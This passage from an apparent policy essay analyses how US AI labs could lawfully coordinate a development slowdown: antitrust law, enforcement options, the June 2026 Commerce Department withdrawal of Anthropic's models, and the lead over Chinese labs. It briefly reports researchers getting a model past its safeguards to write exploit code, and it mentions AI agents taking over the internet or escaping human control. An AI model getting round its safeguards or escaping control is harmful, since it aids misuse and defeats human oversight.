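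Both sides can cite a Supreme Court decision on whether there was an agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), film distributors had each received a letter that proposed a common plan and showed that the others had received it too. The Court held that they could form an illegal conspiracy by knowingly going along with the plan, even if they never met to agree on it. Amodei's essay was a far more public invitation. But under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs need facts that suggest a real agreement rather than separate decisions that happen to look alike. "Dario is right" is an opinion, and nobody had named a limit. The plaintiffs say Altman committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators, but those do not slow a lab down. The July statement was a request to the government, and the law generally protects such requests.

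The case therefore looks weak as an account of what the labs had agreed by September. An actual agreement to slow down would be much easier to challenge, because plaintiffs could quote its terms.

The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if self-serving private agreements controlled its safety. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a lab slowing down alone. According to Fortune, they also accept that labs may ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

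The companies did not immediately comment on the suit. Levine reports that by 3 October all four had received the complaint but none had answered it in court. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court scheduled a first case conference for 23 December. No judge had yet ruled on any of the claims or allowed the four plaintiffs to represent other subscribers.

### The charge of self-interest

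David Sacks dared the labs to slow down without Washington's permission (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). He added that they should ask for nothing in return, and that product liability, rather than a system of government approvals, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026).

Others on both the right and the left agree with him. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) includes the complaint that the labs want to suspend antitrust law so they can "form a cartel". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

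Some officials who could help the labs are sceptical too. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* gives the administration's view, using business slang in which a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors.

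The accusation covers two ways of profiting. In a cartel, the leading labs would all cut their research spending at once, keep charging the same prices and keep their lead. With regulatory capture, they would support rules too expensive for smaller companies to follow. Either would be worth a lot of money to a lab that expected most of its profits to come from existing models.

Sacks is right about the law, since any lab can legally slow down alone. But he doesn't answer the labs' main worry, that stopping alone mostly changes who is in front. The newsletter writer saanyaojha defends Amodei's motives in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, noting that he asked for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead and kept asking as Anthropic caught up and took the lead. Asking for both a law and an antitrust exemption is also consistent if the exemption is meant to cover the months before the law is in place.

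The terms of an agreement are a better test than the labs' motives, because a lab could be entirely sincere about the danger and still make money from the agreement. A compute cap that applied only to frontier labs would let smaller companies catch up, while a costly licence for every developer would keep them behind. Labs could also agree to keep prices and customers out of their discussions, and to spend what they save on published safety research, as Lifland and colleagues proposed. Critics would then have less reason to suspect that the labs were slowing down for profit.

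### Lawful routes to a joint slowdown

Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks the labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes existing routes to coordination, which offer different degrees of protection and oversight. For labs that want to slow down together, the question is which of these routes could cover a delay.

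| Route | Could it cover a joint delay? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Petitioning government | Labs may ask for a delay together | They may not start one while they wait |
| Agency guidelines | Only if the agencies address it | Courts do not have to follow them |
| Justice Department review letter | Possibly, for a specific plan | Customers and states can still sue |
| Voluntary agreement under section 708 | Possibly | Needs a finding of a threat to national defence |
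| Exemption by statute | Yes, if Congress writes it that way | Needs Congress |
| Rule imposed by law | Yes | Needs Congress, and replaces the agreement |

Petitioning the government is the easiest of these. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had campaigned together for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not apply to joint efforts to influence legislation, even when the companies want to harm a competitor. Labs could therefore probably draft a law to slow AI development and lobby for it together.

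The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration among competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) wants it to include "safe harbors", conduct the agencies promise not to challenge, for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center asks for more certainty about standards and safety testing. The International Center for Law & Economics wants favorable treatment for safety standards that stay open and nondiscriminatory. It also wants to bring back a general safe harbor for companies with a combined market share of up to 20%, though this would be of little use to the leading AI labs. The agencies were still working on the new text in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

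A company can request a review letter by describing a specific plan, and the Justice Department then states whether it currently intends to challenge it. This is quicker than legislation, and the labs would learn the department's position before acting. But the department can change its mind, and the letter doesn't stop anyone else from suing. A waiver of the kind Amodei requested would have the same weakness if it came from an agency, because federal officials can decline to sue but cannot cancel a customer's right to sue under a law that Congress passed.

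Section 708 of the Defense Production Act comes closer to what the labs need, because it offers a legal defence against antitrust suits without a new law. It works roughly like this:

1. The president, or an official acting for the president, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence.
2. Officials and companies work out a voluntary agreement under government supervision.
3. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC, confirms that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose.
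4. Companies that follow the agreement can use this as a defence if someone sues them.

The government has mostly used such agreements to increase the supply of goods and services. One secures commercial ships for military transport, and another coordinated medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Using one to slow AI development would be new, and a court might question whether Congress intended it. The section would reduce the legal risk of joining a slowdown, but because membership is voluntary, it would not make leaving hard. The agreement would also need support from an administration that regards the labs' request as an attempt to shut out competitors.

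Congress could write its own exemption, using existing laws as models. Felstead describes one, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that qualifying research ventures are judged under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. The act expressly excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions that reduce a demonstrated risk, with a time limit and a transparent review. A 2015 cybersecurity law went further by exempting the sharing of information about threats, but that exemption would not cover a delay.

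Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that at one stage of the negotiations in 2026, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. The *Buist* plaintiffs pointed out in their September complaint that Congress had not enacted any exemption.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One noted the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another cited the *Professional Engineers* decision and warned that agencies might start trading off competition against whatever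 social goal was fashionable.

The Chamber published no vote counts and chose the panel itself, so the survey shows the range of opinion better than it shows how common each view is. It is also easy to misread, because an expert who thinks existing law can handle a joint slowdown may mean either that judges would allow it or that they would rightly forbid it.

One panellist preferred advance government regulation of frontier AI to an agreement between labs. Felstead also considers a legal requirement the cleanest way to arrange a pause. If a statute required every frontier developer to stop at a certain threshold, the labs would be obeying the law rather than conspiring, and most of the antitrust problem would disappear. In June, he saw no sign that such a law was imminent.

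## Who could punish a breach, and with what?

If courts will not enforce a pacing agreement, someone else has to penalize labs that break it. Many others could try, including a lab's own researchers, who can resign, and the US Commerce Department, which in June 2026 made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models within hours.

An invented example helps to compare the penalties. A lab earns $40 billion a year and expects to gain $2 billion by secretly breaking the agreement. It thinks it has a 50% chance of being punished, so the penalty must exceed $4 billion to deter it.

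### What private parties could do

| Sanction | Who would act | How quickly | Could it cost this lab $4 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad publicity | Evaluators, journalists, rivals | Days | Only if others react to it |
| Loss of staff | Researchers and recruits | Days if they leave together, otherwise months | Yes, but only in a mass departure |
| Loss of customers | Businesses and subscribers | Weeks to years | Unlikely |
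| Agreed damages | The other labs | Months or years | Only if a court or arbitrator awards them |
| Money held in escrow | A neutral trustee | Days after an auditor's finding | Yes, if the deposit is large enough |
| Expulsion from an industry body | The other members | Weeks | Unlikely |
| Worse insurance terms | Insurers | Usually at the yearly renewal | Unlikely |
| Refusal of chips or cloud service | Suppliers | Hours for cloud, months for chips | Yes |

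Amodei puts a lot of faith in reputation. In the second part of his pacing essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in that practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is his account of his own company's influence, and it concerns good practices that a lab wants people to know about, whereas a lab that cheats will try to keep it secret.

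A lab's staff can put pressure on its leadership quickly, but they may have a financial reason not to punish a breach. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees were defending a popular chief executive and, in many cases, the value of their own shares. Breaking a pacing agreement would probably raise the value of those shares, at least until the breach was discovered.

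Customers have even less reason to punish a lab that cheats. They might leave a lab that had put their data at risk, but a lab that secretly exceeds a research compute cap ends up with a better model to sell them.

Escrow looks more promising. Each lab would deposit money with a trustee, who would pay it out if an agreed auditor found a breach. The money should probably go to a charity, because rivals who stood to receive it would have a reason to make false accusations. A deposit of 10% of annual revenue would be $4 billion for the lab in the example, and smaller labs would deposit less.

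Escrow also avoids part of the antitrust problem, because the labs would not have to ask a court for damages. Once the trustee had paid out a cheating lab's deposit, that lab would need a court's help to recover it, and judges are often unwilling to help either party to an illegal bargain. However, the cheating lab could go to court before the trustee paid, and customers or state officials could still challenge the whole scheme. American courts also refuse to enforce agreed damages that exceed a reasonable estimate of the harm, so the labs would have to justify the amount.

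Expulsion punishes a lab only if the lab loses something it needs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group through which several labs share safety research, doesn't control anything a lab needs to operate. If members gave it that control, they could run into another antitrust problem. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, and enforced the boycott with their own inspectors, tribunal and fines. The Supreme Court found the scheme illegal even though the designers wanted to stop what they saw as theft.

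Insurers could punish a breach by charging the lab more or refusing to cover accidents that followed it. They have had more influence in nuclear power, where operators must carry accident insurance. No US law requires frontier labs to insure against a catastrophe, so a lab that disliked the terms could go without insurance.

Suppliers of computing power have the most leverage. If the lab in the example could not serve customers, it would lose $4 billion in a little over five weeks. But suppliers would lose money too, and some own part of the labs they supply. Amazon is both a major investor in Anthropic and a provider of its computing power (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Google supplies Anthropic and also competes with it. Suppliers normally sign contracts for years of service, so any right to cut off a lab that breaks the agreement would have to be in the contract from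 the start. Several suppliers acting together would also risk the same legal trouble as the dress designers.

A mass walkout or the loss of cloud service could hurt a lab just as quickly, but staff and suppliers would have to act against their own financial interests. A trustee holding the labs' money in escrow would not have to, so escrow looks like the most dependable of these sanctions, as long as every lab pays in before any of them is tempted to cheat.

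### Broken promises and the FTC

Any government penalty would have to come from existing law, because the White House Accord contains none. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a lab says publicly that it waits 60 days before using a new model for research and then doesn't wait, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. The agency would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which may be difficult because most subscribers have never heard of waiting periods.

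The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order, and the company pays penalties if it breaks the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises. In 2019 it paid $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, for violating the order. A penalty of that size would deter the lab in the example, but the labs could not wait seven years for it.

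The FTC is already looking at the labs' conduct. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had confirmed an investigation into possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena doesn't mean that a company has broken the law, but evidence about safety incidents could show whether a lab kept its public promises.

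The FTC also enforces antitrust law, so labs would be asking it to punish a company for leaving an arrangement that the agency might consider a cartel.

### State laws and the European Union

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

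- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report when they release a new frontier model;
- tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The duty to follow the framework is useful for pacing because a lab could include a waiting period in its framework, and California could then punish the lab for breaking it. But the penalty needed in the example is 4,000 times the $1 million maximum. A lab can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

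SB 53 also protects employees from retaliation if their job is to assess or manage critical safety risks and they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. An engineer who came across a secret training run might not have a job that qualifies for this protection, and breaking a private agreement isn't by itself a violation of the law. It would be one if the lab had put the agreed limit in its framework.

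New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation, which Anthropic supported in all three states. These laws help outsiders find out what labs are doing, but they don't limit how fast labs can develop AI.

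The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict the model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

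For the lab in the example, a 3% fine would be $1.2 billion. Losing access to European customers could cost more. But the Commission tends to be slow. Under a separate law on online platforms, it opened a case against Musk's X in December 2023 and issued a €120 million fine two years later. If a lab exceeded a compute cap in an American data centre while its European products met the rules, the Commission might have no grounds to act.

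### Eighteen days in June

The June 2026 episode is the best evidence of what a government can do when it wants to act fast, although it had nothing to do with a pacing agreement.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to be covered.

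The 30 days were a compromise. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May. That draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing of AI models. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without statutory authority.

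A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department saying it now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even if that person was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

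The two sides disagreed about why this had happened. According to David Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein relays, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor software flaws, all already known, and said the government had provided only verbal evidence.

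Later tests mostly support Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the report came from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested Fable's original and improved safeguards, and agreed that both were extremely strong.

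On 26 June the department allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to general use the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models, faster warnings about ways round its safeguards, and computing power for joint research. In the letter lifting the controls, the department reserved the right to bring them back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

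If the lab in the example earned half its revenue from two models, losing them for 18 days would cost it about $1 billion. That is less than the EU's maximum fine, but Anthropic could not know on 12 June that the order would last only 18 days.

### Power that is fast but unpredictable

The order affected other labs almost immediately. OpenAI had planned a wider launch of its new GPT-5.6 models, but on 26 June it limited them to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as objecting to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default". The government approved a broad release in July.

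OpenAI might have agreed to this anyway. But Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that companies across the industry now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". That seems right, because labs can refuse a government request, but in June they saw what happened to a company that reportedly did.

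Commerce acted quickly by skipping most of the usual checks. It used an "is informed" letter, which can impose a licence requirement on one company without a public rulemaking. Kessler confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was required. He also denied that a phone call had prompted the order, and said the government had assessed the risks itself.

The legal basis was also untested. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. One rule it cited covers military-intelligence users in certain countries, as the Harvard Law Review noted, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. A customer with employees in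 Canada sued to overturn the order. Rozenshtein still thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face.

It is harder to say whether the government singled Anthropic out. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the June order as selective treatment of a disfavoured company. It reports that in February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Cato Institute argued that if such restrictions were lawful and necessary, the government should have applied them to many more models from other labs. This does not prove a political motive, since officials had a specific report about Fable. But in an impartial process, the government would have published reasons that people could check.

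Unpredictable punishment weakens deterrence in a pacing agreement, because a lab compares its chance of being punished if it cheats with its chance if it complies. Suppose cheating would gain a lab $2 billion and carry a 50% chance of a $5 billion penalty. If labs that comply are never penalized, cheating has an expected cost of $2.5 billion, so the lab does better by complying. If labs that comply have a 20% chance of receiving the same penalty for some other reason, cheating adds only $1.5 billion to the expected cost, and the lab does better by cheating.

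Export controls are also poorly suited to punishing a breach. The June order restricted who could use two models, but it didn't limit how much computing power Anthropic used for research or stop it from training its next model. A lab that broke a cap on research compute could lose sales under such an order and still keep its lead.

The rules have not become much clearer since. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In September, the advocacy group Protect Democracy went to court to obtain information about it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). In October, the public still did not know which models the framework covers, among other things, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

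### Should government be able to block training or release?

Days before the Commerce letter arrived, Amodei had called for a law that would let the government block dangerous models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared it to aviation regulation. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models, and the government could stop or reverse a release only if the dangers those tests covered posed an unacceptable risk. His June complaint was about the process, since he wanted the government to have this power under clear rules that applied to every lab.

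Anthropic's accompanying proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would add civil penalties that are tied to a lab's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. Unlike the fixed fines in state law, these would grow with the company. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the proposal also covers whistleblower protection and a system for assigning evaluators, so that labs can't choose the most lenient one. Under the proposal, Congress could override state AI laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

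The June version concentrated on deployment. Amodei's November outline, which also covers training and internal use, is much more relevant to pacing.

Democrats would need many Republican votes to override a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of both houses. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, told Stanton that a bipartisan approach was possible but not likely. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, was more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside his own company.

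The administration has shown it is willing to block models, so it might accept a law that gave it firmer authority to block them. It has less reason to accept court review and published criteria, which would limit what it can already do by letter. A blocking law with those safeguards therefore looks unlikely before the next presidential term, unless a serious accident changes enough minds.

Opponents of a blocking power worry most about abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who blocks one company's model but approves a model from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It still thinks the executive branch may need a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the decision. It cites two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address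 some of these issues.

There is also a free-speech objection, because American courts are very suspicious of laws that require permission to publish. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, count as speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. The objection is stronger against a ban on publishing weights than against a limit on running chips.

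A
 power to block models also needs a standard for when to use it. Anthropic warned in June that if a narrow way round the safeguards were enough to justify a recall, labs would essentially have to stop releasing frontier models. Stopping a training run is harder to justify than stopping a release, because officials have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of OpenAI's federal plan, found that the plan's obligations depend on earlier steps that it doesn't spell out. The government needs a reliable test, and people who can run it, before it can fairly block a model for failing.

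Finally, a fair process takes time. If a lab breaks a 60-day waiting period and officials need six months of hearings before they can intervene, the lab will have finished the forbidden research before they decide. A law could instead let officials issue an emergency order to stop the work for perhaps 14 days, and require them to show a judge their evidence before extending it. If the government turned out to be wrong, the lab would lose two weeks.

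## Can an agreement last if China and open-weight developers stay outside?

A blocking law would apply only to developers under American jurisdiction, and a pacing agreement only to the labs that signed it. Neither would cover Moonshot, a Chinese lab whose best model was about three months behind the American frontier in December 2026. Moonshot's models are also open-weight, meaning that it publishes their trained parameters and anyone with enough chips can run or modify them.

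Amodei accepts that outsiders limit how far American labs can slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises his view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If democracies slow by more, Amodei thinks those projects could pull ahead. The projects would run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and even if they avoided a disaster, they could give China the means to dominate democracies militarily.

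### How long is the lead?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. For each open-weight model, it finds the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on an index combining many tests. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

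These gaps depend on when companies release their models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day every day after that. Two earlier Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, were 130 and 95 days behind at release.

Other measures give a somewhat longer lead. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) cites the research group Epoch AI, which calculated an average gap of about four months between open and closed models. Mozilla gets 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of task that AI can complete. The gap is wider in hacking. Epoch estimates that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind, and it is the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

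The lead might shrink even without a slowdown. In Mozilla's analysis, the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This extrapolation is fragile. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring models from different periods with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

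These figures compare open models with closed ones, so they measure the American lead over China only indirectly. The comparison is a fair substitute because the strongest open models are mostly Chinese. All four 2026 releases on a timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) are from Chinese labs. But labs in both countries may have better models that they have not released, so the true lead could be longer or shorter than three to seven months.

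### How quickly would a slowdown use up the lead?

Suppose American labs are L months ahead, and labs in both countries normally make one month of progress per month. An agreement reduces the American labs' speed to s, while Chinese labs move at speed c. If c is greater than s, the lead runs out after

L/(c − s) months.

By then, the agreement has delayed American labs by (1 − s)L/(c − s) months.

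A four-month American lead over Chinese labs illustrates Amodei's rule. If American labs work at half speed and Chinese labs at full speed, the lead lasts eight months and the agreement produces a delay of four months. If American labs stop completely, the lead lasts only four months, but the delay is still four months. As long as Chinese labs keep going at full speed, the delay equals the initial lead, however much American labs slow down.

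The result changes if the slowdown or American policy also affects Chinese labs. The table still assumes a four-month lead and American labs working at half speed. The speeds for Chinese labs are invented.

| What happens to Chinese labs | Their speed | Lead lasts | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| They continue as before | 1 | 8 months | 4 months |
| They go faster by using methods that American labs have already published | 1.25 | 5 months | 3 months |
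| They slow down because half their progress came from copying new American work | 0.75 | 16 months | 8 months |
| Tighter export controls slow them by a fifth | 0.8 | 13 months | 7 months |
| They depend on copying, and export controls slow the rest of their work by a fifth | 0.65 | 27 months | 13 months |

Published methods help a follower catch up, but a follower that depends on a steady supply of new ideas has less to copy once the leader slows down. Theft is a greater threat to the lead, because a lab that steals the best American model on the first day of a slowdown erases it immediately.

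Amodei wrote in his September essay that an extra "year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But if Chinese developers continue at full speed, a lead of three to seven months allows a delay of only that length, which is a problem for his plan. Only the last row of the table reaches a year.

American labs could also fall behind if they overestimated their lead. If they thought they were six months ahead but were really three months ahead, a year at half speed would leave them three months behind. They would be wise to end the slowdown well before their estimated lead runs out, which would shorten the delay further.

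### Could export controls lengthen it?

Amodei proposes slowing Chinese labs as well. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China.

Anthropic says that with such measures the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028, according to cryptonewz's *Anthropic Outlines 3 Measures to Keep US Ahead of China in AI*. That lead would be enough for the slowdown Amodei wants, but it might come too late. In September he feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

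It is also unclear how much more the controls can do. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* cites an estimate that the total computing capacity of Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. With such a large gap in chips, Chinese models' lag of only a few months needs some explanation.

Anthropic says Chinese labs stay close to American ones by using smuggled chips, American chips in foreign data centres, and distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. It says they have used thousands of fake accounts to collect those answers. If Anthropic is right, better enforcement could lengthen the American lead a lot, but it would help less if Chinese labs have simply learned to do more with fewer chips. Anthropic competes with these labs, so it has a commercial reason to prefer its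 explanation.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but he doubts that a longer lead would make the country safer. He points out that having a better model doesn't produce drones, and that China might lead in factories or robotics while the United States led on benchmarks. He also cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to a lasting advantage. In that case, the controls that gave American labs more time to work on safety would also make a war more likely.

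### What open weights change

Open-weight developers cause a separate problem, because nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. In June, Anthropic was able to switch off Claude Fable 5 and add a new filter before bringing it back. With an open-weight model, users who already have a copy can ignore an updated version or remove the safeguards.

Safety-gated release keeps a capability out of public hands only until an outsider publishes a similar one. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June. Moonshot published a model that beat Fable 5's overall score on 4 November, and Amazon published one that matched it on 1 December. The overall score may exaggerate how closely these models match Fable 5 at hacking, the ability that worried the department. Defenders could use such a delay to fix the software flaws that the new models are likely to find.

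Open weights do less damage to a research compute cap. Someone who downloads Kimi gets a model a few months behind the frontier, but not the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a better one. A small company or criminal group could misuse the model without threatening to overtake a frontier lab.

American open-weight developers could join an agreement, or Congress could require them to follow the same rules. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would not have stopped anyone from publishing Chinese models abroad, and in December the best Chinese open-weight model was three months ahead of the best American one.

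### Is any slowdown a gift to China?

Some critics think American labs should not use up any of their lead. Trump responded to the September essays and posts by saying that whoever wins with AI wins, as reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) agrees with him.

In August, Mark Zuckerberg warned that a policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at significant risk while foreign models raced ahead (quoted in Douglas, 2026, *AI: Between Two Monsters*). Douglas adds that Amodei's plan requires the United States to hold back before it can know whether China will do the same. David Sacks sometimes sides with these critics, but in September he dared the labs to slow down.

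Zuckerberg's worry is reasonable, because a month is a large share of a lead of about three months. But he was talking about releases, and a lab that delays a release can keep training while its competitors wait longer to distil the new model. A month's delay to release therefore shortens the lead much less than a month without research. The critics also need to explain how a country would benefit from winning if nobody could control the winning model. Bauschard notices the same gap in Amodei's argument, where AI is likely to escape human control in one passage and is an obedient weapon of the Chinese state in another.

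### Pausing first

The AI Futures Project starts from the same short lead and reaches the opposite conclusion. Lifland writes that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. The group therefore thinks an international deal is probably necessary, and sees a domestic slowdown mainly as a way to get one. Its plan has three parts:

1. The United States pauses AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious.
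2. It tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
3. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race whatever happens, American labs resume, but only as fast as they need to in order not to lose. Meanwhile, the United States looks for ways to slow China down.

China has little reason to believe American warnings about AI while American labs are accelerating. A pause would be more convincing than a speech because the labs would be giving up some of their lead. But it would also limit the time for negotiations. In the example above, a complete stop uses up a four-month lead in four months, so Chinese officials could gain by letting the talks drag on.

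Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to stop and later resume from a worse position. Amodei also rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project's third step reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because American officials would have to recognise, while the US still had a lead, that talks had failed.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress unless both sides slow down. Export controls would then be something to bargain with. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's plan to keep the controls in place while seeking coordination. If the United States will keep its controls whatever China does, they may slow Chinese labs, but they give China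 no reason to sign an agreement.

### A treaty with China inside it

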